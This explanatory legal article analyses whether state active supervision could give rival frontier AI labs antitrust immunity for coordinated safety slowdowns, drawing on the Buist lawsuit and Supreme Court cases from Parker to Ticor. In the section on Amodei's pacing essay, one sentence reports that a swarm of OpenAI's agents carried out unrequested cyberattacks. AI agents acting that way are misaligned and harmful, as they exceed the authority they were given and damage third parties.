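# Active state supervision of safety agreements between rival AI companies

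## What is active supervision, and why would AI companies need it?

Active supervision is a requirement of United States antitrust law. Companies that agree to limit competition among themselves usually risk breaking federal law, but the law does not apply when the limit is truly a state's own policy. To prove this, the companies must show, among other things, that state officials have the power to review their particular conduct and reject any that departs from state policy, and that the officials use that power. Courts developed the rule in disputes over wine prices, doctors and title insurance. It became relevant to AI in 2026, when frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, began to discuss in public whether they should slow down together, and some of their customers sued them for it.

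### What federal antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A restraint is the limit on competition that an agreement imposes, such as a minimum price or a promise to hold back a new model for six months. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so two labs that promise each other to delay a model may well violate it, while a lab that decides on the same delay by itself does not.

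Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, a full inquiry that weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A narrower group falls under the per se rule, which means the court condemns the agreement without hearing its justification. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output are close to it. This is awkward for anyone who wants labs to pause together because, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, such a pause is on its face a promise among rivals to halt work on new models and keep them off the market.

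A safety agreement might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not reopen that question for their own trade. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier labs, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction, but a company's lawyers cannot rely on that.

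AI companies also risk treble damages. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times the proven loss, plus legal fees, and even a small loss per subscriber adds up to a large sum across a class of millions. Even if federal enforcers promise not to sue, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general still can.

Antitrust fears seem to have discouraged collaboration between the labs long before anyone sued. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the labs do not collaborate more. This evidence is second-hand, and a company with other reasons for not working with rivals might use antitrust as an excuse. But it fits what the labs have said in public for years.

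### The raisin case and the two conditions

State-action immunity is the rule that federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints that are truly a state's own policy. It goes back to a California raisin programme. Under a 1933 state law, growers could petition a state commission for a scheme to control the marketing of their crop. If the commission approved a scheme after a hearing and enough growers voted for it, the scheme bound every grower in the zone. The programme for the 1940 raisin crop let growers sell only about 30 per cent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels. The rest went into pools controlled by a committee, so that a glut would not lower the price.

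A grower and packer named Brown sued the state's director of agriculture to stop the scheme. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court assumed that the scheme would have been illegal if the growers had set it up by private agreement. But California had adopted and enforced it, and the Court found nothing in the Sherman Act suggesting that Congress meant to restrain a state carrying out its legislature's commands.

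The policy was immune even though most of the people who paid for it lived outside California. Nearly all the raisins eaten in the United States came from that one zone, and at least nine tenths of California's crop left the state. This suggests that a single state could shield an agreement about products sold across the whole country. But the Court warned that a state cannot confer immunity merely by authorising people to violate the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful.

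In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court set out a test for distinguishing a state policy that private companies carry out from a cartel that a state has approved. The test has two conditions, and private parties must meet both.

The first condition is clear articulation, which means the state must have deliberately adopted a policy of displacing competition in the field. Granting a general power to make contracts or run a business is not enough. A statute would very probably satisfy the condition if it provided that frontier labs may agree to limit the development or release of dangerous models, and that the state intends those limits to replace competition on speed. A legislature can meet this condition by careful drafting.

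Active supervision is the second condition, and drafting alone cannot meet it. State officials have to keep supervising for as long as the companies want protection. The Court explained what this requires in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) and *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), and the private parties lost both cases on this point. A safety agreement is an agreement between rival frontier labs that coordinates or limits their conduct for stated safety reasons. A state body, here called the agency, would have to examine what the labs had agreed and be able to refuse it. No such body has yet reviewed a safety agreement, and no court has applied the active supervision requirement to one.

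### The proposal to slow down together

AI labs are interested in safety agreements because they face a problem that none of them can solve alone. In an essay that Felstead examined in June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, said that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company argued that a pause by one lab alone would only change who was in front. The response to a 2023 open letter gives some support to this argument. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

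Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Two things had convinced him. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and in a recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

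1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

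The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes the passage in which he wrote that the government would not have to take part in the labs' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

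His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day. Altman later added, perhaps unwisely from a legal standpoint, that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not believe it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates that statement to two days after the essay. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

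### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* alleges that the four companies made a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers therefore get less for their money than they would have under competition. They ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

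The complaint is based on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They argue that asking for a waiver shows the labs knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

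The plaintiffs object to a private agreement made before anyone has granted an antitrust exemption. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani reports that they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption.

The first dispute is likely to be over whether there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough on its own. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day could simply share an opinion. But the Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that competitors can form a conspiracy without formally exchanging promises, if they know that a plan calls for joint action and then take part in it. Lehane's statement about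 weeks of joint work therefore looks more useful to the plaintiffs than the friendly replies do, although much depends on what the work was, since sharing notes on a security flaw is very different from agreeing on a release date.

Press coverage had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

According to the complaint, no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency has compelled the labs' conduct. If the labs had acted under a state programme, they could have pleaded state-action immunity, and the dispute would then have been over whether the state had actually supervised them.

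### The federal response

Amodei had asked Washington for help, and the response was mostly unfriendly. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticizes technology companies, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful firms an antitrust exemption to collaborate.

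The enforcers were hardly more encouraging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", a business term for building defences against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations.

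Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. At the end of that month, the White House gathered technology leaders around an accord on AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Each lab can police itself without talking to the others, but if the labs agree on how to do it, section 1 of the Sherman Act may apply. A White House accord does not amend that Act.

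A slower federal process is also under way. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000, which explained how they judged collaborations between competitors. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into a replacement, and the FTC took comments until 24 April. Felstead notes that several submissions asked for protection for safety work among AI labs. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines would help lawyers predict what the government will challenge, but they would not bind a court or stop the next group of subscribers from suing.

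Amodei had moved towards legislation by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. He also changed his second step from coordination among companies, as it had been in September, to governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. The change could matter legally, because a lab that obeys a binding legal limit is not conspiring with anyone. But such a limit would take an Act of Congress. Felstead regards a statute as the cleanest solution but thought it the least likely in the near term.

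### Could a state do it instead?

On 29 September, eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that AI companies do not need federal help to coordinate on safety measures, because state governments already have the authority to let them do so without violating federal antitrust law.

The claim that states have the power to do this is well supported. Under *Parker*, a state needs no federal permission, and the immunity applied even though the raisin growers dominated the national market. The protection would also be more useful to a lab than guidelines or a promise from the enforcers, because it is a defence against private plaintiffs as well as the government. The title's "any state" is less well supported. Although any state can pass the statute, far fewer may be able to staff an agency that understands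 what a frontier lab has agreed to and can tell when the safety reason is weak.

Critics argue that exemptions invite collusion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled the long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects that Amodei, who is proposing to set the pace, runs the company currently in the lead. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown in which every company keeps its place benefits the leader.

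Some critics also question whether the labs need an exemption at all. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If so, state supervision would matter mainly for the agreements that carry the most antitrust risk, most obviously limits on development or release.

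This criticism counts less against Feldman and colleagues, because the critics are mostly attacking a federal exemption. At worst, such an exemption would let the companies make an agreement that nobody checks, which state-action immunity does not allow. If the labs use a safety agreement to protect their prices or keep out a newcomer, an agency that is doing its job will find and strike out the offending term, and the labs have no immunity if it isn't. On paper, the active supervision requirement therefore addresses the fear of collusion better than a simple exemption from Congress would.

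Active supervision does not fully answer this concern, because the test is only whether a restraint is the state's own policy, and that policy can still favour the state's home industry. California's raisin programme openly favoured its growers at the expense of raisin buyers in other states. A state that has frontier labs, or wants them, might have similar reasons to supervise them leniently while subscribers across the country bore the cost. Zephyr Teachout's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) lists immunity from the laws against collusion and federal preemption of state laws among the things AI companies have been asking for. These requests could conflict, because preemption, depending on how Congress worded it, could also eliminate the state programme that would have given the companies immunity.

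## What did the Supreme Court require in Midcal, Patrick and Ticor?

In four cases between 1980 and 1992, the Supreme Court refused immunity even though a state was somewhat involved in the private conduct. In some of the cases officials had no power over the private decision, and in others they had the power but did not use it.

### Wine prices in California

The two conditions for immunity come from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California law that let wine producers decide what wholesalers could charge shops. Producers and wholesalers had to file with the state either contracts fixing a brand's resale price or price schedules. If a producer had not fixed a price by contract, wholesalers had to post one, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the same trading area. Anyone who sold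 for less risked being fined or losing their licence.

In July 1978 the state's alcohol regulator charged Midcal Aluminum, a distributor in southern California, with selling 27 cases of wine below the prices in the Gallo winery's schedule. Midcal admitted the charge and asked a state court to block the pricing law as a violation of the Sherman Act. The court did so, following an earlier California decision about a parallel rule for spirits. The judges in that case had noted that five leading brands of gin all sold in the state for $4.89 a bottle. The regulator did not appeal, but an association of liquor retailers did.

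Lawyers call this arrangement resale price maintenance, and the Supreme Court treated it as illegal at the time. Congress had let states authorise it from 1937 but withdrew that permission in 1975, so the wine law needed some special protection to survive. The retailers argued that the Twenty-first Amendment, which gives states broad power over alcohol, protected the law, but they lost on that point. They also claimed state-action immunity.

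All eight justices who took part agreed that the law met the clear articulation requirement, because the legislature had stated its purpose openly. But it failed the active supervision requirement. California authorised private companies to set prices and punished anyone who undercut them. The state did not set the prices itself, review whether they were reasonable, regulate the terms of the producers' contracts, monitor the market or re-examine the programme. The Supreme Court called the arrangement a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over what was essentially private price fixing.

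California's officials enforced wine prices against Midcal, but the producers had already set those prices, and no official had the job of asking whether Gallo's prices were good for California. If an agency fined frontier labs for breaking a release timetable it had no say in, the labs would very probably lack antitrust immunity, as the wine producers did.

The Supreme Court also described what supervision had been enough in earlier cases. In the raisin case, a state commission had to approve the growers' marketing scheme after a public hearing. In *New Motor Vehicle Board v. Orrin W. Fox* (1978), California held a hearing whenever a car dealer protested against a rival opening nearby, and the Court found immunity. Arizona's ban on lawyers' advertising was immune in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977) because the state's supreme court re-examined the policy when it enforced it. By contrast,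 a majority found no immunity in *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), where a state agency had passively accepted the prices and terms that an electricity company filed. The Court added in a *Midcal* footnote that a state may go further and run the whole liquor trade itself, as Virginia did. That would also be immune, because the state would have replaced private business decisions with its own.

### Spirits prices in New York

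Seven years later New York's pricing law failed on the same ground, although its officials had done more than California's. In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule that required liquor shops to charge at least 112 per cent of the wholesaler's posted price for a single bottle. Shops mostly bought by the case, and the state let wholesalers cut the case price without cutting the bottle price. If a wholesaler posted $10 for one bottle but sold the case at $8 a bottle, the shop still had to charge at least $11.20, 40 per cent more than it had paid.

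Wholesalers advertised the case discounts in trade publications as a guarantee of large markups, sometimes above 30 per cent. They also told shops to buy heavily in a cheap month, because the wholesalers would raise the bottle price the next month and the legal minimum would rise with it. In June 1981, the shop that brought the case sold two bottles to state investigators for 18 per cent more than they had cost it. This was below the legal minimum, and the shop received a ten-day suspension and lost a $1,000 bond.

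New York had a better argument for immunity than California. A judge on the state's highest court pointed out that the liquor regulator could let individual wholesalers depart from their posted prices and individual shops sell below the minimum for good cause. The regulator had issued the bulletin on case discounts in response to market conditions, and the legislature often considered changing the system. But wholesalers still set the prices, and the Supreme Court replied in a footnote that neither the monitoring nor the legislature's periodic reviews exerted "any significant control" over retail prices or markups.

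In another footnote, the Supreme Court suggested that it might have counted as active supervision if New York had simply ordered shops to charge 12 per cent more than they actually paid. The legislature itself would then have chosen the margin, and wholesalers could not have used the rule to inflate it. The Court did not have to decide the question.

Within a month, the attorney general of Kansas, Robert Stephan, advised the state's liquor regulator that the Kansas pricing law had the same problem. A Kansas board could adjust the minimum markup on spirits and met every quarter to review it, but had not changed it for about ten years. Stephan (1987), in *Attorney General Opinion No. 87-26*, concluded that the state had a mechanism for controlling markups but, as a practical matter, had not actively used it. He added that even adjusting the markup would not have been enough, because distributors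 could still change the posted price to which it applied. An attorney general's opinion does not bind a federal court, but Stephan treated unused power as inadequate five years before the Supreme Court did so in *Ticor*.

### A surgeon in Oregon

*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) is closer to the problem of safety agreements than the alcohol cases are, because the private parties said they were protecting people from harm. Hospitals use peer review, in which doctors judge other doctors' work, to decide who may practise there. This is a sensible way to catch dangerous surgeons, but it also lets doctors vote on whether a competitor may stay in business.

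Astoria, a town of about 10,000 people, had one hospital, and most of its medical staff were partners or employees of the Astoria Clinic, a private group practice. Timothy Patrick joined the clinic as a surgeon in 1972. A year later the partners invited him to become a partner, but he declined and set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then avoided dealing with him and sent surgical patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away. Clinic surgeons refused to provide backup for his patients, and clinic doctors criticized him for not having adequate backup.

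In 1979 a partner at the clinic complained to the hospital that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The hospital passed this and other cases to the state's Board of Medical Examiners. Another clinic partner chaired the committee that investigated them and drafted the board's letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick challenged the proceedings in court. In 1981, at the request of a clinic surgeon, the hospital reviewed Patrick's privileges (his permission to treat patients there), and its executive committee recommended ending them. The partner who had made the 1979 complaint chaired the panel that heard Patrick's defence, and its members refused to testify about any personal bias against him. Patrick resigned before the panel reached a decision.

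Patrick had already sued under the Sherman Act. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find for him only if the doctors had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. They found for him and awarded $650,000, which the court trebled. The appeals court agreed that there was substantial evidence of bad faith and called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional". But it threw out the antitrust award on the ground that Oregon had a policy in favour of peer review and actively supervised it.

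The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, with one justice not taking part. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a private party who restrains competition is probably serving its own interests, so immunity should cover only acts that, in the state's own judgment, further the state's policy. To ensure this, state officials must "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts" and must reject any that conflict with the policy.

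Under that formula, officials "have" the power only if the law lets them overturn the private decision, and they "exercise" it only if they actually review decisions. The acts must be "particular" ones, so approval of peer review in general would not cover the removal of one surgeon. The Supreme Court added that some state involvement or monitoring is not enough, because the state must have ultimate control over the challenged conduct.

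The doctors named three state bodies that they said supervised peer review in Oregon. The Supreme Court examined each of them:

- **The Health Division** licensed hospitals. Oregon law required hospitals to set up peer-review procedures and look at them regularly, and the division could take a hospital to court or revoke its licence if it failed to do so. But the division had no authority over the decisions that came out of those procedures, and it could not even judge whether a hospital's procedures were good ones. Patrick was complaining about the attempt to end his privileges. A state body that could check only whether a procedure existed was not supervising that.
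- **The Board of Medical Examiners** licensed doctors. Hospitals had to tell it promptly when they ended or restricted a doctor's privileges, apparently so that it could consider whether to act against the doctor's licence as well. Nothing in Oregon law let the board reverse the hospital's decision, and the doctors could not show that it had ever claimed such a power.
- **The state courts** were the last candidate. It was not clear that they could review a private hospital's decision at all, because in the two cases that the doctors cited the Oregon Supreme Court had only assumed that they could. Even then, it had said that a judge should do no more than check for a reasonable procedure and for some evidence that the doctor endangered patients. A judge who stopped there would never ask whether the decision agreed with state policy. The Supreme Court left open whether a more searching kind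 of court review could ever count as active supervision.

The Court's reasoning in Patrick about Oregon's Board of Medical Examiners is probably the most useful for AI. Officials often learn about private conduct from mandatory reports, and a state that required labs to report their joint decisions would know a good deal about them. Oregon's board also received reports, but its knowledge of the decision did not make it the state's decision because the board had no power to change it.

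The doctors also argued that patients would suffer, because good medical care depends on effective peer review and doctors would not take part openly if they risked antitrust liability. The Supreme Court did not deny this, but said that it was an argument about whether antitrust law should apply to medicine and should be made to Congress. Congress had already passed a statute in 1986 that protected peer review by doctors who reasonably believed they were furthering good care, and that left states free to give more protection, but it came too late for the doctors in Astoria. Courts would probably give the same answer to a frontier lab that argued that coordination prevents catastrophes, because even a good safety reason does not make a private agreement the state's own.

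### Title insurers and the negative option

In *Patrick* the officials lacked the power to intervene, so the Court did not need to decide what would happen if officials had ample power but hardly used it. It faced that question in *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992).

Title insurance protects the buyer of a property, or the bank that lends against it, if someone else turns out to have a claim to it. Before issuing a policy, the insurer or its agent searches the public records and examines what they show about who owns the land. The policy then covers problems that the records could not show, such as a forged signature or a missing heir, and mistakes in the search. In 1985 the FTC accused six of the largest title insurers of fixing the fees for searches and examinations. It did not challenge their uniform rates for insuring the risk. One company settled. The five that contested the case had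 57 per cent of an industry that took in $1.35 billion in 1982.

The insurers agreed on their fees through rating bureaus, private bodies they had organized to set uniform rates for their members. The states licensed the bureaus and authorized them to set joint rates. Insurers can have a respectable reason to work together on prices, because pooled data on past losses helps each of them estimate risk. The administrative law judge who heard the FTC's case found no evidence that the bureaus pooled data for this purpose. The bureaus usually looked at profitability studies based on the cost of searches and examinations, then set one rate for members whose costs differed.

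The states approved the rates by a procedure known as a negative option. A bureau filed its proposed rates with the state insurance department, and they took effect unless the department rejected them within a set time, such as 30 days. The department could study the filing closely and reject it, but if nobody there read the filing, the rates still took effect.

By the time the FTC filed its complaint, the insurers had abandoned the bureaus. They did so between 1981 and 1985, after private plaintiffs brought numerous suits for treble damages. The judge let the case continue because nothing would stop the insurers from starting again. The FTC's original complaint covered 13 states, but only four were left when the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The FTC conceded that all four had clearly articulated a policy of allowing joint rates, so the outcome depended on what their officials had done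 to supervise those rates.

### What the four states did

Wisconsin's insurance commissioner had a duty to examine the rating bureau regularly and could reject its rates after hearings. According to the findings that the Supreme Court summarized, the state held no such hearings and made no examinations. When the bureau filed new rates in 1971, the commissioner asked for supporting data but approved the rates without it, and the data did not arrive until 1978. In 1981 the bureau asked for an 11 per cent increase, and the commissioner's office approved it after checking that the supporting figures were accurate. Nobody asked about the insurers' expenses, although an official testified that the office could not really scrutinize the rates without doing so. A year later the office read another proposed increase only cursorily, did not check the figures, and let it take effect by not objecting.

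Montana's record was shorter. Its bureau made one major filing, in 1983, and sent a representative to discuss it with state officials. The officials said the rates could take effect immediately but the bureau would have to provide more data on profits. The judge found no evidence that the bureau ever provided the data.

Connecticut had the power to audit its bureau and hold hearings on rates but did neither. The bureau asked for two major rate increases in about fifteen years. The state requested more information about the first, in 1966, and later approved it, apparently without getting an answer. In 1981 the bureau asked for a 20 per cent increase. An official testified that he had carefully reviewed that filing and discussed its components with the bureau, but that some of the expense figures had seemed quite high and he had no authority to question them.

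Arizona law required the insurance director to examine the bureau at least once every five years. The state licensed the bureau in 1968 but had not examined it by the time it closed in 1981. In 1980 the department announced a comprehensive investigation but did not carry it out. A later federal appeals court decision in the same dispute, the Third Circuit's *Ticor Title Insurance Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1993), adds that the department never disapproved any of the bureau's rate filings or held a public hearing on them.

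Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the judge, the FTC and the appeals court came to three different conclusions about whether this was adequate in the same four states.

| State | Administrative law judge, 1986 | FTC, 1989 | Third Circuit, 1991 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Not supervised | Not supervised | Supervised | Not supervised (Supreme Court, 1992) |
| Montana | Supervised | Not supervised | Supervised | Not supervised (Supreme Court, 1992) |
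| Connecticut | Not supervised | Not supervised | Supervised | Not supervised (Third Circuit, 1993) |
| Arizona | Supervised | Not supervised | Supervised | Not supervised (Third Circuit, 1993) |

### The test that the Court rejected, and the one it adopted

The Third Circuit had ruled for the insurers in all four states, using a test from another appeals court that almost any working insurance department could meet. The Supreme Court summarised the test as whether a state's regulatory programme was "staffed, funded, and empowered by law". In full, the test also required declared standards of state policy, a way to enforce the programme in state courts, and some basic level of activity aimed at making private companies follow the state's policy.

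In Ticor, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that staff, funding and legal powers were not enough to establish active state supervision. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that these might be a starting point for the inquiry, but that the potential for supervision could not substitute for a decision by the state. When private parties set the prices and the state has only a veto that it may or may not use, the companies must show that officials "have undertaken the necessary steps to determine the specifics" of the scheme.

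Kennedy compared the court's inquiry to one about causation. The state must have exercised enough "independent judgment and control" that the details of the rates resulted from its own deliberate intervention, and not simply from an agreement among the insurers. In Wisconsin, the rating bureau chose the 11 per cent increase. Officials confirmed that the supporting figures were accurate, but the increase would have been the same if they had not checked.

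The insurers replied that, under Wisconsin and Montana law, a department's silence counted as approval of the substance of a filing. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because of the findings about what officials had actually done. At most, officials had checked the mathematics, and they had not checked some filings at all. The state courts could not make up for this lack of supervision because they had so little agency work to review.

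Kennedy wrote that the purpose of the test was to determine whether the scheme was the state's own, not whether the state had met "some normative standard, such as efficiency". Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, doubted that judges could separate the two questions. Federal courts grant immunity out of respect for a state's right to regulate, and they would show little respect if they withdrew it whenever they thought the state had regulated badly. A department that studied the insurers' costs and then approved an overly generous rate would still have supervised them. On the same reasoning, frontier labs should not lose their protection because an expert later testifies that the agency approved a six-month delay when four months would have been enough. They could lose it if the agency had never formed its own view of the six-month period.

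Thirty-six states joined a brief against the insurers, even though a generous immunity rule would seem to give states more power. They included Wisconsin and Montana, whose own supervision was in question. Only four states, led by California, filed a brief supporting the insurers. The larger group feared that under a generous rule a state could displace antitrust law by accident, merely by regulating an industry. The Supreme Court agreed, and gave the example of Michigan, which may regulate its electricity companies without meaning to let them monopolize light bulbs.

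Kennedy also wrote that "Federalism serves to assign political responsibility, not to obscure it." If a state wants to let rivals fix their prices, its voters should be able to see that the state is responsible. A clear statute is not enough, because it usually shows little more than that the legislature did not act by mistake. It does not show whether anyone in the state government approved the particular price that people paid.

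### An earlier negative option that passed

The insurers had a precedent in *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985). Trucking companies in North Carolina, Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee had formed rate bureaus and sent joint proposals to state commissions. A proposed rate took effect if the commission did nothing within a set time, but if the commission scheduled a hearing, the rate needed its approval. The Supreme Court held that the truckers were immune.

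The Supreme Court never examined the states' supervision of the truckers in any detail, because the federal government had conceded that it was active. The dispute was about clear articulation, in particular whether a state must compel companies to restrain competition or may simply permit them to. The Court held that permission is enough if the state's intention is clear. This would help frontier labs, since a state would be more likely to allow safety agreements than to require them.

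In *Ticor*, Kennedy explained why the truckers' case, *Southern Motor Carriers*, did not protect the title insurers. The government had conceded active supervision in that case, and the concession had some basis in fact, because a trial court had found that the commissions held regular hearings on rates, starting from the industry's proposals. No court had found anything comparable in Wisconsin or Montana. *Southern Motor Carriers* therefore does not prove that a negative option is safe.

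### What Ticor left open

The Supreme Court cautioned against reading the decision too broadly, given how serious price fixing is, how far private companies were involved throughout, and how clearly supervision was absent. It did not call into question systems in which regulators use sampling or a set rate of return to supervise comprehensively without controlling every detail. An infrequent lapse in supervision would not necessarily defeat antitrust immunity either, but Wisconsin could not rely on that allowance because its lapses were not infrequent.

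Kennedy also said that he was not requiring any particular form of regulation where the state's aim is something other than uniform prices, so it is uncertain whether a limit on releasing models would face the same scrutiny as a fixed fee. The Court also did not decide whether state-action immunity applies the same way when the FTC sues under its own statute instead of the Sherman Act. The FTC had argued at other times that it does not, but did not press the argument here.

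These reservations are valid, but they offer little reassurance to a company that must act before a court rules. None of them specifies how large an agency's sample must be or how many lapses are too many.

### Connecticut and Arizona on remand

The Supreme Court decided only the Wisconsin and Montana cases. It sent the Connecticut and Arizona cases back to the Third Circuit, which was to apply the stricter test and reconsider how much deference it owed to the FTC's findings. In July 1993 the Third Circuit upheld the FTC on both states, reading the Supreme Court to mean that "a state's rubber stamp is not enough".

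Arizona law let rates take effect if the state did not respond within 15 days, but in practice the bureau waited until the director had stamped its filings "approved". This did not help the insurers, because the FTC had found that officials approved the 1968 rates without any substantive review and had relied on the bureau's assurance that the rates reflected what competition had produced in the past. So an agency that signs every filing must also examine what is in it to cure the weakness of a negative option.

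The Third Circuit thought Connecticut was "a closer question". Officials there sometimes reviewed filings carefully and sometimes barely at all, but they lacked the information they needed to judge whether the rates were appropriate. The official who reviewed the 1981 increase made a real effort, but he could not act on the costs he considered excessive. Of the four states' examples, Connecticut's should worry a conscientious AI agency most, because the agency might study a safety agreement diligently and still lack information, held by the labs, that would show whether the restraint was justified.

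The court deferred to the FTC's finding that Connecticut's supervision was inadequate. It had to accept the agency's findings if substantial evidence supported them, and it could not say that they lacked such support. In a close case, the outcome may therefore depend largely on who finds the facts. The third judge, Samuel Alito, dissented because he thought a separate federal exemption for the business of insurance covered the fees, and he did not discuss supervision.

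The FTC's order, now final, banned the insurers from fixing search and examination fees in the states where it had found violations. It made an exception for joint rates set under a clearly articulated state policy and actively supervised by a state regulator. The insurers could still have asked Wisconsin or Connecticut to let them set rates jointly again, this time with state officials reviewing the filings.

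## What must the agency examine for its review to count?

*Ticor* established that officials must examine what companies have agreed, but the Supreme Court said little about what that examination must include. Most of the detail comes from the FTC and the lower courts, in disputes involving more ordinary industries than AI.

### A dental board in North Carolina

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state board that regulated dentists. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, and the state's dentists elected them. Dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees from it. By 2003 people who were not dentists were offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board. Most were worried about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers.

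From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers or their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also advised shopping malls to consider expelling whitening kiosks. The newcomers stopped offering whitening. The FTC then brought a case against the board and rejected its safety defence, citing plenty of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

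The board argued that, as a state agency, it needed no supervision. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the board did need supervision because a controlling number of its decision-makers were active market participants, meaning people who work in the occupation the board regulates. Justice Kennedy wrote that professional standards can blend with self-interest in ways that even the professionals find hard to notice. The same could easily happen at a frontier lab, where a researcher may sincerely believe that a rival's next model is dangerous and the lab would also gain if the rival had to wait.

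The board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, so the Court had no system of supervision to assess. Kennedy nevertheless listed the few requirements that are constant:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the private decision, and not merely the procedure that produced it.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify the decision.
- The state must actually make a decision, because the mere potential for supervision is not enough.
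- The supervisor may not itself be an active market participant.

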